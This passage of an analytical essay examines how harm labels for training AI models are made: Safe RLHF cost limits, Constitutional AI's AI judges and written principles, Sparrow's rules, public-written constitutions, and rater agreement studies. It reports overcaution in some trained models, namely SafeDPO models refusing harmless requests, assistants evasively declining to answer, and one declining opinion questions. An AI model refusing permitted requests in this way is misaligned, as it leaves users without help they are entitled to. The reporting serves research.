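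Even this limit allows some offsetting, because it adds up the improvements and ignores positions where the new model is worse. It guarantees a lower overall risk only when those reversals disappear. A developer can reduce the problem by giving the worst answers more weight. The cost model rated 97% of answers safe from the version that counted only the most harmful answers, compared with 93% from Safe RLHF, but that version's helpfulness scores were lower. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts the models had not trained on, GPT-4o-mini rated this version's answers better 29% of the time and Safe RLHF's better 25% of the time, with ties in the rest.

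Limiting the average cost remains the usual choice. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty, but still applies it only when the average cost of a batch exceeds the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates text. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still called the average form the "standard constrained RLHF objective", and took its harm scores from a cost model released by the Peking University team. New experiments are therefore still shaped by decisions about harm that this team and its roughly 70 raters made in 2023.

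### One question in place of two

A different objection is that developers shouldn't weigh separate scores at all. *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, an online post, bases this argument on the philosopher Ruth Chang's work. Two values are incommensurable if no common scale measures both, but things that have those values may still be comparable in a specified respect. In Chang's example, justice and mercy have no common unit, but a policy of proportionate punishment does more for a state's legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a ticket.

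If helpfulness and harm are also incommensurable, you can't tell from a helpfulness score of 3 and a harm score of 2 whether an assistant should give the answer. The post predicts that models trained to combine such scores will do badly in situations their designers didn't foresee. It recommends asking raters one overarching question instead, such as which answer they prefer "with respect to benefiting humanity".

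The messages example shows why this is attractive. A user might want to read a partner's messages out of jealousy, or because she believes he is planning to hurt their child. A rater who considers the whole case can weigh privacy differently in each situation. The two-question method also has a drawback, since Dai and colleagues found early on that raters could have trouble understanding dimensions the researchers had separated artificially.

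But separate scores can still reflect context, because both models score an answer together with its prompt. The cost of B can therefore fall when a child is in danger. At any point in training, though, λ, the rate at which harm counts against helpfulness, is the same for every prompt. The objection to that rate is good, but it is weaker against RePO, which trains safe answers for helpfulness alone and needs a rate only for unsafe ones.

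Dai and colleagues also tried something close to the proposal, asking raters for a single overall preference. Raters agreed 61.7% of the time, compared with 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety when judged separately. The researchers approved less than 80% of the sampled labels, down from at least 90%. Ordinary RLHF on the single labels made the model notably more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

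This evidence favours separate questions for training, but it doesn't refute the proposal. An overall preference is not a judgment about what benefits humanity, and higher agreement among raters doesn't make their labels more correct. If the raters disagreed because the choice was morally difficult, their answers to the single question recorded a real disagreement that the separate questions left out.

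A reply to the post questions whether major developers combine separate scores without regard to context, and adds that no one yet has access to a goal like benefiting humanity. Neither the post nor the reply mentions that raters' answers to the overarching question would still be comparisons, with no zero point. Raters could record that one response is better for humanity than another, but not that the assistant should give neither.

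### Lines and priorities outside morality

Some newer methods replace the cost model with a simple rule that puts safety first. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, describe the rule used in SafeDPO, a 2025 method that trains a language model directly on comparisons and safety labels. If raters preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, SafeDPO reverses the pair, so training treats the safe answer as the winner no matter how much more helpful the unsafe one was. If both answers are unsafe, it discards the pair.

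Cherednichenko and Klypa trained several open models on the PKU-SafeRLHF data and found that SafeDPO was among the best methods at resisting harmful requests. But models trained with SafeDPO also gave less useful answers and refused more requests that only sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a frozen computer program. The priority rule may not be the cause, since a similar method without it had the same problems.

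Limits and priority rules resemble the way people often treat moral wrongs. In moral judgment as Kalderon describes it, some considerations no longer count in favour of an act. This description fits SafeDPO's treatment of B's helpfulness better than it fits a penalty that enough helpfulness could outweigh. A cost model with a limit on each answer would treat helpfulness in nearly the same way as SafeDPO.

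But people who aren't making moral judgments also follow this pattern. A diner with a nut allergy rejects every dish with nuts in it, however good it tastes, and doesn't think eating nine safe dinners makes a dangerous tenth acceptable. She is protecting her health and doesn't object to other people eating nuts. A company may refuse to pay for any hotel above €150 a night and let its employees choose the most comfortable one below that price. A cost model trained on an employee's choices would put its zero at €150, even if the employee thought the rule was silly.

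The researchers chose the zero in Safe RLHF much as the company chose its hotel limit. Many of the raters might have put it in the same place, but we can't tell from their labels.

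## Written principles in place of raters' own sense of harm

When researchers decide most of what a harm label means, they may not need raters to apply it. They can write down their standard and have a language model make the comparisons. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) did this at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*, keeping human labels for helpfulness but using AI feedback for harm. For each comparison, they gave the model a principle, a written sentence about what to count as better or worse, and they called the list of principles a constitution.

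### From a sentence to a label

The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful, which often complied with harmful requests. In one example, a user asks how to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers had the model criticise its answer, following an instruction drawn at random from a set of 16, and then rewrite it. The new answer warned that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. They did this four times for each of 182,831 red-team prompts, about three-quarters of them written by a model, and trained a new model on the rewritten answers.

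The new model then wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate language model, acting as the judge, received the conversation, the two answers labeled (A) and (B), and one of 16 principles for comparing them. The judge's prompt ended with "The answer is:", and the researchers recorded the probability the judge assigned to each letter.

Suppose the judge gives 48% to A, 12% to B and the rest to other continuations. Scaled to add up to 1, the two figures become 0.8 and 0.2. The researchers trained the reward model on these "soft" labels instead of a simple win for A. If *q* is A's share and Δ is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the penalty is

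$$L=-q\ln\sigma(\Delta)-(1-q)\ln\sigma(-\Delta)$$

where σ is the logistic function. The penalty is lowest when σ(Δ) equals *q*, which for 0.8 means a gap of about 1.4. With a rater's click, *q* is 1, and the penalty keeps falling however far apart the scores move.

Soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that verdicts it gave a probability of 80% matched those of Anthropic's researchers about 80% of the time. Like a cost in Safe RLHF, a soft label therefore reflects how predictable a verdict is, not how serious the harm would be.

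The researchers also tried having the judge reason step by step before choosing. This made large models more accurate, but the reasoning usually ended by naming an answer, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Models trained on these labels gave more extreme responses, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. A probability of 99% became 60%, a log-odds gap of only 0.4, the same as when six out of ten raters prefer an answer. A bomb recipe and a tactless joke could therefore get the same label if the judge's reasoning ended in a firm choice both times.

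The researchers then combined the AI harm labels with 135,296 human helpfulness comparisons and trained one reward model on both. Constitutional AI separates only the questions, while Safe RLHF also separates the scores.

### Sixteen principles and several questions

Bai and colleagues say they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way. Some are plainly moral, such as choosing the more ethical and moral answer, or the answer someone like Gandhi might give. Others also involve manners, such as choosing an answer that is polite, pleasant or unlikely to offend.

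Two of the 16 principles mention neither harm nor ethics. One asks for the most thoughtful, respectful and cordial answer, and the other for a friendly, amiable, conscientious and socially acceptable one. If each principle came up equally often, about 23,000 of the 182,831 harm labels were made using one of these two. Three more principles ask for helpfulness along with harmlessness, which would affect about 34,000 labels. In those cases the judge had to weigh both qualities together, although asking about them separately is supposed to keep them apart.

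For the request for a partner's messages, a judge applying a principle about illegal, unethical or immoral activity would probably prefer answer A, the refusal. A judge applying the principle about cordiality might prefer answer B if it were warmly worded, even though it gives the instructions. The reward model learns from both verdicts, but its training data doesn't include the principle behind each one. How often a principle is used therefore acts as its weight, without anyone having to decide how much cordiality should count against privacy.

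One published example shows how much the result can depend on which instruction is drawn. A user asks how to steal from a grocery shop. In its third rewrite, the model writes that theft is illegal and adds a request not to commit a crime. Its next criticism, apparently prompted by an instruction about young children, is that talk of illegality may be too intense for them. The fourth rewrite leaves out the law, although nothing in the request suggests that the user is a child.

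### How the labels compared with raters'

Before replacing the raters, Bai and colleagues tested whether language models could recognise the better of two answers. They used 438 pairs that Anthropic's researchers had written and ranked, about half of them deliberately difficult. The results suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) would do about as well as a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

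Crowdworkers then compared the finished assistants in conversation and found the ones trained on AI harm labels significantly more harmless than the one trained on human harm labels. Having the judge reason first made the assistant slightly more harmless and apparently slightly less helpful.

The clearest difference was in evasiveness. When a user asked about the best career path for a woman, the assistant trained on human labels said it was unable to respond. The one trained on AI labels recommended any career she cared about that used her talents. Assistants trained on AI labels were almost never evasive, though too much training made them preachy or oddly soothing. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one overtrained assistant firmly rejected the idea and then assured the user that they were valued.

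However, the crowdworkers in this test had new instructions to prefer an answer that explained its objection over one that avoided the subject if both were equally harmless. The raters who produced the older harm labels had no such instruction and probably favored evasive answers. Under several of the written principles, the judge also had to avoid preachy or accusatory answers. The AI labels therefore had an advantage, because they were based on a standard closer to the one used in the test.

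The experiment shows a practical advantage of written principles, since a developer who regrets rewarding evasive answers can rewrite a few sentences instead of paying for tens of thousands of new labels. It doesn't show that a language model judges harm better than people do, because the human raters weren't given the same 16 principles.

### Human judges with one rule at a time

Human raters can also apply written rules. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind model that answers factual questions. One rule was "Do not make statements which are threatening." Each participant tried to get the model to break one particular rule and then said whether it had. A reward model learned to predict these judgments for each rule. After training, Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of such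 conversations.

The researchers also tested whether specific rules work better than a general one against harmful statements. In about half of 1,078 conversations, participants tried to make the model break a specific rule, and in the rest, the general rule. Other raters then judged the conversations under both kinds of rule.

| Measure | Specific rules | General harm rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.53 | 0.37 |
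| Accuracy of a trained classifier (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| The same with half the training data | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The accuracy figure is the chance that the classifier scores a conversation that breaks a rule as riskier than one that doesn't. Both classifiers learned from raters' verdicts on the specific rules, but only one had labels showing which rule each verdict was about. That classifier was more accurate with half the data than the other was with all of it.

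As with the BeaverTails checklist, higher agreement does not have to mean that raters agree about morality. One rule forbids financial advice. Participants who were looking for harm in general seemed less likely to try to elicit it, even though their instructions listed it as an example. Financial advice apparently didn't come to mind when they thought of harm. If they later marked it as a violation, they were probably following an instruction.

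In at least 19 of 566 conversations (about 3%), participants testing the general rule found harms that no specific rule covered, all involving misinformation or dangerous information. A list of specific rules makes judgments more uniform, but raters can't use it to record an objection that its authors didn't foresee.

OpenAI researchers brought the two approaches together in 2024 with rule-based rewards, in which a language model checks answers against detailed written rules.

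### One principle for everything

At the other extreme, a constitution might need only one idea. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) wrote nine principles that all amount to "do what's best for humanity". One is to choose the answer that someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer. They compared these with principles aimed at five specific traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation.

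The most informative comparison used the same questions and answer pairs and changed only the principles. The reward model trained with the targeted principles was slightly better at detecting the traits, while the one trained with the general principles was better at recognising ordinary harmful language. The wording of a principle therefore affects what a model learns.

The general principle also worked surprisingly well compared with training on human labels. The test used 500 pairs of answers for which four crowdworkers had agreed on the more harmless one. The largest model trained with the general principle, on a broader set of questions, picked that answer more often than a model of the same size trained on human helpfulness and harm labels. The model trained with the principle was given no examples chosen to teach it about toxic or abusive language, so it must have drawn on what the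 judge had already learned about harm from ordinary text.

Kundu and colleagues regard this as a potentially huge problem. The AI system has to decide what is good for humanity, and they expect its interpretation to vary by culture, language and era. A judge trained mostly on text in which people treat a partner's phone as private would probably prefer answer A, while one trained mostly on text from families who share their phones might prefer B. Someone who read only the principle could not tell which to expect. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) similarly argues that transparency may suffer when a principle is vague enough to apply to everything.

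One result may be an example of such gap-filling. When the researchers asked an assistant trained with the general principle whether it would say that "we should welcome immigrants", it declined, saying that AI systems should not express opinions on social and moral issues. None of the nine principles requires neutrality, and a person who loved humanity might well speak up. A comparison model trained on the same human helpfulness data but with the older constitution stated opinions more readily. The two models also learned from different kinds of prompts, so the general principle may not fully explain the difference.

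Developers still have to choose between rules and judgment. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its assistant Claude. It mostly explains values and relies on the model's judgment, but it also includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's Model Spec combines rules that no user can override with defaults that users can change. When a document leaves more to judgment, labels based on it depend more on the model's training.

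### Principles from the public

People other than a model's developers can write its constitution. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region, but all had some familiarity with generative AI. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable proposals.

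To choose among these, the researchers sorted voters into two groups with similar opinions and multiplied the estimated share of each group that agreed with a statement:

$$\text{consensus}(s)=P(\text{agree}\mid \text{group 1})\times P(\text{agree}\mid \text{group 2})$$

The effective threshold was 0.723. A statement with 95% support in one group and 77% in the other would pass, with a score of about 0.73, while one with 99% and 60% would fail. This threshold favours rules that both groups accept and excludes a moral conviction that one group holds strongly and the other rejects.

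About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in the one Anthropic was using for Claude. The public emphasized impartiality and access for people with disabilities more. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Raters found the model trained on Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless, by 22 Elo points, so it would win about 53% of comparisons.

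The models also differed in what they would discuss. When both were asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the scientific evidence and the other refused to answer. Huang and colleagues think this difference reflects the public's emphasis on objectivity, although they did not directly measure how closely either model followed its principles.

Voting on a principle is in one way better evidence of a moral attitude than choosing an answer, because the voter has to endorse a general rule for everyone's chatbot. But many of the winning rules are about quality of service. Under one, the judge chooses the answer that is easiest to understand, and under another, the friendliest. The researchers used the constitution for the comparisons that had once been about harm, so those labels now also reflected clarity and friendliness.

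The researchers also let the model, rather than the public, decide what to do when the public's rules conflict. Someone could vote both for helping users as much as possible and for respecting people's privacy without ever considering answer B. The researchers made further choices when they merged statements and reworded them as instructions. *C3AI* (2025) later added another stage of selection, using 300 harmlessness conversations from HH-RLHF to reduce 58 of Anthropic's principles to 15, which were then used to train a model.

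### What an explicit reason adds

Bai and colleagues argue that publishing tens of thousands of human labels reveals little about the aims of training, because nobody can take in their combined effect. Anyone can read 16 written principles and object to one of them. A principle also applies to every case of its kind, even where its author would like an exception. Tastes aren't open to objection in this way, and they don't commit a person to treating similar cases alike. Someone can hate coriander without having a reason, and she isn't inconsistent if she enjoys a dish that contains it.

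Basing AI harm labels on written principles brings them closer to moral judgments, which people usually expect one another to justify with reasons that apply to everyone. But writing down a taste doesn't turn it into a moral view, though it does make the taste easier to apply consistently. A newspaper's rule about commas is also explicit and general, as is a principle that a judge should prefer the more pleasant answer.

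The written reason may not determine the verdict. Bai and colleagues found that the model's criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. For large models, skipping the criticism made no noticeable difference. The number of principles also had little effect on how harmless the rewritten answers were. The instructions may have worked partly by prompting the model to be harmless in whatever way it had already learned.

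In the comparisons by Kundu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, changing the principles changed the results, which suggests that principles are more than reminders. The judge probably attends to the features of an answer that a principle points to and weighs them according to its training.

A researcher could measure the two influences by having the judge compare the same answers with no principle, with the usual one and with one that reverses it. Suppose the judge gives A, the refusal, an 80% chance of being less harmful with no principle and 82% with one about privacy, so the privacy principle has very little effect. If a principle that allows parents to read messages when a child is in danger lowers the figure to 30% in such a case, the judge is responding to the principle. If the figure stays near 80%, its judgment comes from its earlier training.

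### Whose attitude the label records

A judge that applies a written principle may have no moral attitude of its own. Kundu and colleagues are careful not to claim that their models have desires or preferences, even when the models produce statements about having them. A language model that prints "A" after reading a principle need not be averse to snooping or ready to blame anyone for it. In this respect it resembles the members of Björnsson and McPherson's imagined community, who apply labels but are unmoved.

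The wording of some principles makes this more likely. Under one, the answer to choose is the one a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. A good mimic could apply this principle without caring about ethics, because it concerns how somebody else would behave. Of the five readings of a harm label, applying an instruction fits best, perhaps combined with a factual belief about what people call harmful.

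If the judge has no attitude, the moral content of its labels might come from the people who wrote the principles, as it can when raters follow a checklist. But those people never see most of the answers that the judge compares, and it may apply a principle to a case they hadn't thought of. If the judge prefers an answer because the answer is cordial, they may be appalled by that choice, even though they endorsed cordiality in general. The label would then record the opposite of their attitude to the answer.

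The moral attitude behind a label could also come from the people who wrote the judge's training text, since their views affect how the judge applies "harmful" or "ethical". But they disagreed with one another, and few of them were writing about AI assistants. A harm label can therefore be about a moral matter without expressing anyone's moral attitude to the answers it compares. When a human rater gives the label, we can at least ask whether it expresses their attitude.

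A defender of AI feedback could reply that people also learn morality by applying rules they didn't write. A child at first leaves other people's letters alone because her parents told her to. Later she applies the same rule to a friend's phone, feels guilty when she breaks the rule, and perhaps objects when her parents read her diary. Her attitude is no less moral because it began as an instruction. On this view, the fact that an AI judge got its standard from people doesn't settle whether the standard is now its own.

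That seems right about origins, but the child has changed in testable ways. She may still object to snooping even when her parents permit it, just as children in the moral/conventional task objected to hair-pulling. A comparable judge would keep its verdict on answer B after a developer supplied a principle permitting such answers, and its reason would be the partner, not merely habit. A developer would have mixed feelings about that result, because such a judge would be harder to steer with written principles.

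The reply also applies better to the assistant than to the judge. The child's attitude develops because applying the rule changes her. Kundu and colleagues did not train their judge further, so making comparisons did not change it. Only the models trained on its labels could have learned from them.

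## How far raters agree with each other and with themselves

Published reports on the main datasets include measurements of how far raters agree with each other. Few developers ask the same rater the same question twice, although this is the better way to find out whether she had a settled view.

### Agreement between raters

In the larger version of BeaverTails, an average of 3.34 raters judged each question-answer pair. Ji and colleagues report that two raters gave the same safety label 81.68% of the time, but agreed on only 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harm comparisons.

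People who click at random also agree some of the time. To correct for this, researchers compare the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ that random clicking would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. BeaverTails raters called 44.64% of answers safe and 55.36% unsafe. Two raters who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree on about 50.6% of answers (0.4464² + 0.5536²). When raters compare two answers, chance agreement is 50%, provided they can't declare a tie and don't favour one position on the screen.

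| Judgment | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, safety label | 81.7% | 50.6% | 0.63 |
| BeaverTails, helpfulness label | 62.4% | 50% | 0.25 |
| BeaverTails, harm label | 60.9% | 50% | 0.22 |
| Safe RLHF, helpfulness | 69.0% | 50% | 0.38 |
| Safe RLHF, safety | 66.5% | 50% | 0.33 |
| Safe RLHF, one overall preference | 61.7% | 50% | 0.23 |
| HH-RLHF, workers against researchers | about 63% | 50% | 0.26 |

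The corrected values are approximate. If raters could declare ties, chance agreement would probably be lower and the corrected values higher. In the table, the safety figure from Dai and colleagues is also assumed to refer to comparisons rather than safety labels.

If raters judged harm by shared moral convictions and helpfulness by individual taste, they should agree more about harm. In both Peking University datasets, they agreed slightly less. These figures don't support that account, but they don't show that the harm labels are a matter of taste either. Many of the prompts ask for something dangerous, and it may be hard to say which of two bad answers is worse.

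The harm figure for BeaverTails, 61%, is also surprisingly low, given that the guide required raters to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one. Two raters who saw the same safety labels should have agreed on every mixed pair, meaning one with a safe and an unsafe answer. If half of the pairs were mixed and raters chose at random on the rest, they would still agree 75% of the time. For random choices on the rest to bring agreement down to 61%, only 22% of the pairs could be mixed. Perhaps mixed pairs were that rare, or raters worked from different safety labels for the same answer, or the figure measures agreement on whole rankings. If raters did share labels and follow the rule, their agreement on the pairs left to their own judgment was below 61%.

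Agreement also depends on which answers are being judged. In a study by Ji and colleagues, people, GPT-4 and a moderation model judged answers from four language models to 140 red-team prompts. The three kinds of judge disagreed much less about the two models that gave mostly safe answers. A developer could therefore raise the agreement rate by including more answers that are obviously safe.

### Agreement with the researchers

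The raters for these datasets were selected for their agreement with the researchers. About 70 of roughly 200 candidates passed a test that required at least 90% agreement, and later checks on their labels required the same. Dai and colleagues didn't aim for complete agreement, partly because of the cost and partly because it might pass on the researchers' own biases.

If two raters each give the researchers' verdict 90% of the time, and their departures from it are unrelated, they will agree with each other on a yes-or-no question 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. The agreement rate for BeaverTails safety labels is 81.68%. The match may be a coincidence, but it means shared training is enough to explain the highest agreement rate in the table. The raters may also have shared the moral views behind the checklist, but we can't tell from the agreement rate.

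The same calculation doesn't work for comparisons. If two raters each match the researchers on 90% of pairs, they can disagree with each other on at most 20%, even if they never differ from the researchers on the same pair. Yet Dai and colleagues' raters disagreed on about a third of their comparisons. The researchers therefore probably approved some labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves. For example, a researcher may accept a rater's ranking of two robbery plans as reasonable, though he would have ranked them the other way round.

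When raters gave one overall preference, approval fell below 80% and agreement between raters also fell. Dai and colleagues treat both results as evidence for asking about helpfulness and harmlessness separately. But raters had at first struggled with these "artificially decoupled" dimensions, and the researchers wrote two guides to explain them. The higher agreement on separate questions comes from people who had studied how to separate the two. It suggests that raters can learn the distinction, which is useful for a developer, but it doesn't suggest that they already made it when judging right and wrong.

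The raters also had much in common before training. Ji and colleagues say that all had at least a college-level education, and that their similar cultural backgrounds may have narrowed the range of preferences in the data. If they had all grown up thinking of a partner's phone as private, they would tend to prefer answer A, which refuses to help someone read a partner's messages. Their agreement would reflect a shared upbringing, which could have taught them a moral rule, a rule of manners, or both.

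Anthropic selected workers for their writing, not for agreement. Bai and colleagues later compared the workers' choices with those of Anthropic's researchers on about 320 test comparisons and found about 63% agreement, which they called poor compared with similar projects. This figure combines the helpfulness and harm questions and is for agreement between workers and researchers, so it doesn't show how often two workers agreed about harm.

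The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, even though it was trained on the workers' choices. This can happen if the model learns which answer is more popular. Suppose that for every pair, a randomly chosen rater has a 73% chance of picking the more popular answer. Two raters then agree 0.73² + 0.27² = 61% of the time, while a model that always predicts the popular answer matches a rater 73% of the time. A cost model can therefore predict about three-quarters of harm labels even if raters often disagree with each other.

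Asking each rater the same question again would show whether raters are individually unsure or are certain but disagree with each other. Unsure raters would repeat their own choice only 61% of the time, no more often than they agree with another rater, while certain raters would repeat it every time.

### Asking the same person again

Philip Converse made a similar test famous in political science. In 1964 he reported that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same survey question at different times were only weakly related, which suggests that many people had no stable attitude. People express such non-attitudes to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change dramatically when "I don't know" is an option.

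Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check for non-attitudes before deciding how to combine raters' choices. They distinguish non-attitudes from three other categories. People form constructed preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, they choose differently when they hear that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when they hear that it has a 10% mortality rate. Measurement artifacts occur when a rater misreads the answer or the task. The last category is genuine preferences, which may still be unsettled.

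A rater can construct a liking, a moral attitude or a factual belief on the spot. "Constructed preference" describes how firmly she holds any of these rather than their subject, so it is not a sixth reading of a harm label.

Most preference datasets don't record the same person judging the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore used two datasets that come close. In PRISM (2024), people scored chatbots' answers out of 100, and some happened to score the same answer more than once. In PluriHarms (2026), 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, from 0 to 100. Neither dataset contains judgments of which of two answers is more harmful, so the results apply to such judgments only by analogy.

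The researchers first used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

The PRISM figures are hard to interpret because only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers as well as identical prompts, and a rater who scores two different answers differently isn't contradicting herself. The result also depends on which pairs the researchers include. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, they counted 43,933 pairs and found 54.9% of them inconsistent.

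They then narrowed the PRISM cases to 44 in which the prompt, the answer and the chatbot were all the same. The scores in these cases differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. The researchers sorted them by hand:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
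| Measurement artifact | 4 | An answer that merely repeated the question got 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | An answer agreeing that no leader of an insurrection can be a good person got 63 and 85 |

All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries were non-attitudes. Only four cases involved moral or political questions, and none of those was a non-attitude. PRISM therefore doesn't show that most harm labels lack a real view behind them, since people may have a firm view about helping a thief even if they have none about a greeting.

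But this result follows partly from how Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases. They classified a case as a non-attitude mainly when they thought nobody could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. So they would probably have classified a rater who clicked at random on a question about Kanye West as having a constructed preference. The researchers acknowledge that non-attitudes and constructed preferences can look the same from outside. They also examined only inconsistent ratings, so the 57% share of non-attitudes is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

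### The same danger in different words

PluriHarms is more directly relevant to judgments of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues studied seven pairs of similar requests from it and judged the requests in three pairs to be equivalent. For these three pairs, 70.8% of people's scores differed by 15 points or less between the two requests, 12.5% by 16 to 30, and 16.7% by more than 30.

The largest differences came from two requests for instructions to push a nuclear reactor beyond its safety limits. One mentioned overriding "boron control systems" and ignoring alarms, and the other mentioned manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. One person scored the first 100 and the second 0. On average, people also found the first more alarming, scoring it 79.6 and the second 64.7. In contrast, only 5% of people gave very different scores to two harmless questions about the education of Goldman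 Sachs executives.

Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the reactor scores as constructed preferences. That seems right, but it leaves open what people were constructing. Few of them are likely to have known what boron does in a reactor, and the researchers note that people may lack the expertise to judge technical requests. A person may be certain that it is wrong to cause a nuclear accident and still have no idea which request would help someone cause one. Her factual belief about harm would then change with the vocabulary of the request, even though her moral attitude is stable.

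In the other four pairs, one request was worse by a standard the researchers expected most people to accept. In 7.9% of cases, people scored the milder request more than 15 points higher. One person gave 100 to a request to describe children tormenting a stray cat, and 6 to a request for a more graphic story in which the children injure the cat over several days. Ghafouri and colleagues say that no coherent set of values could produce those scores, although the person may have misread the scale. The seven pairs are a small sample, and a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent and which were worse.

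Inattention could explain some of these results. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with content and wording. Carelessness alone would not obviously make people so much less consistent about reactors than about bankers' degrees.

### The verdicts that changed

The best-known number in the paper is that leaving out highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. It rests on a different measure from the ones above. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers kept only the themes on which all three agreed. For each person who had rated at least five prompts in a theme, they calculated

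$$\text{inconsistency ratio}=\frac{\text{variance of her scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of her scores}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that a person's scores within a theme vary as much as a random selection of their scores. Most people's average ratio was below 1.

People in the more consistent half gave harm scores averaging 13.2 points higher. Across all raters, the ratio correlated with the average harm score at −0.65, so people with more varied scores tended to be more lenient. When the researchers simulated panels of five raters, the majority verdict sometimes depended on which half the panel came from.

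In these simulations, each score above 50 counted as a vote for "harmful", and three votes out of five decided the verdict. Panels from the more consistent half of raters reversed the verdict of panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain how they get 18.6% from these counts.

A high ratio is also weak evidence that a rater contradicts herself. Suppose one rater scores five privacy requests 90 each, and another scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as they become more intrusive. The first rater's scores have a variance of 0, and the second's have a variance of 800. If random sets of the second rater's scores have an average variance of 1,000, her ratio is 0.8, and she counts as much less consistent than the first. But she may be more careful, and she might give the same scores a month later.

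The first rater seems to work from a checklist, and once she sees that a request concerns privacy, she needs to know little else. A developer who kept only raters like her would get labels that look more orderly, but might lose the raters who attend to consent, intention and the seriousness of each case. The reversed verdicts show that strict and lenient raters disagree about borderline requests, but not that the strict raters are right. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether filtering raters this way improves a reward model.

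Raters' age, politics, education, religion and psychological traits predicted hardly any of the variation in the ratio. Differences between themes accounted for over four times as much variance as differences between people, so developers can't solve the problem of inconsistency by screening out a few bad raters. People may lack a clear view on some themes, or some themes may contain a wider mixture of mild and serious requests.

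Purely random errors largely cancel out over thousands of labels. If 60% of raters choose A for a reason and the other 40% toss coins, A wins 80% of the comparisons. The coin-tossing narrows the fitted gap between the scores, but A still scores higher. Wording effects don't cancel out when most raters share them. If most raters find "boron control systems" more alarming than "boron levels", the reward model will learn that difference more reliably as raters are added.

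### Different groups and different questions

Two groups of raters can each be consistent and still disagree with each other. Researchers at Google built the DICES dataset (2023) to study such differences. They had large, demographically varied groups judge the safety of the same chatbot conversations. A dataset with three similar raters for each answer can't show whether a disputed label reflects one rater's odd choice or a view many people hold.

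Suppose raters in one country mostly mark answer B, the instructions for reading a partner's messages, as more harmful, while raters in another mostly mark A. The two groups may have different moral views about privacy between couples. They may also expect different consequences, if discovering an affair is more likely to lead to violence in one country. Or they may understand the question differently, with one group taking "harmful" to mean illegal and the other cruel.

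Psychologists who design tests call this last problem measurement non-invariance. To look for it, they compare people from two groups who give similar answers overall and check whether the groups still differ on one item. If the two groups are equally strict about a hundred other answers but differ on B, the disagreement is specific to B. Researchers then have to talk to the raters to find out whether it comes from their values or their understanding of the word.

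The form of the question also matters within a single group. In the Sparrow experiments, raters agreed more when they applied specific rules than when they applied a general rule about harm. Ghafouri and colleagues asked 15 people to rate two pairs of equivalent requests. The mean ratings within a pair differed by 17.7 points on average, but only one of the two differences was statistically significant, and 15 people are too few to support firm conclusions.

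They also recommend letting raters answer "unsure". Without this option, a person who can't decide between A and B has to pick one, and that label looks the same as one given with conviction. BeaverTails raters could record how certain they were, from 0 to 3. Disagreement mostly among uncertain raters would suggest non-attitudes or hard factual questions. If very certain raters disagreed just as often, that would suggest a real dispute or that raters had read the question in different ways.

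### Patterns that would separate the readings

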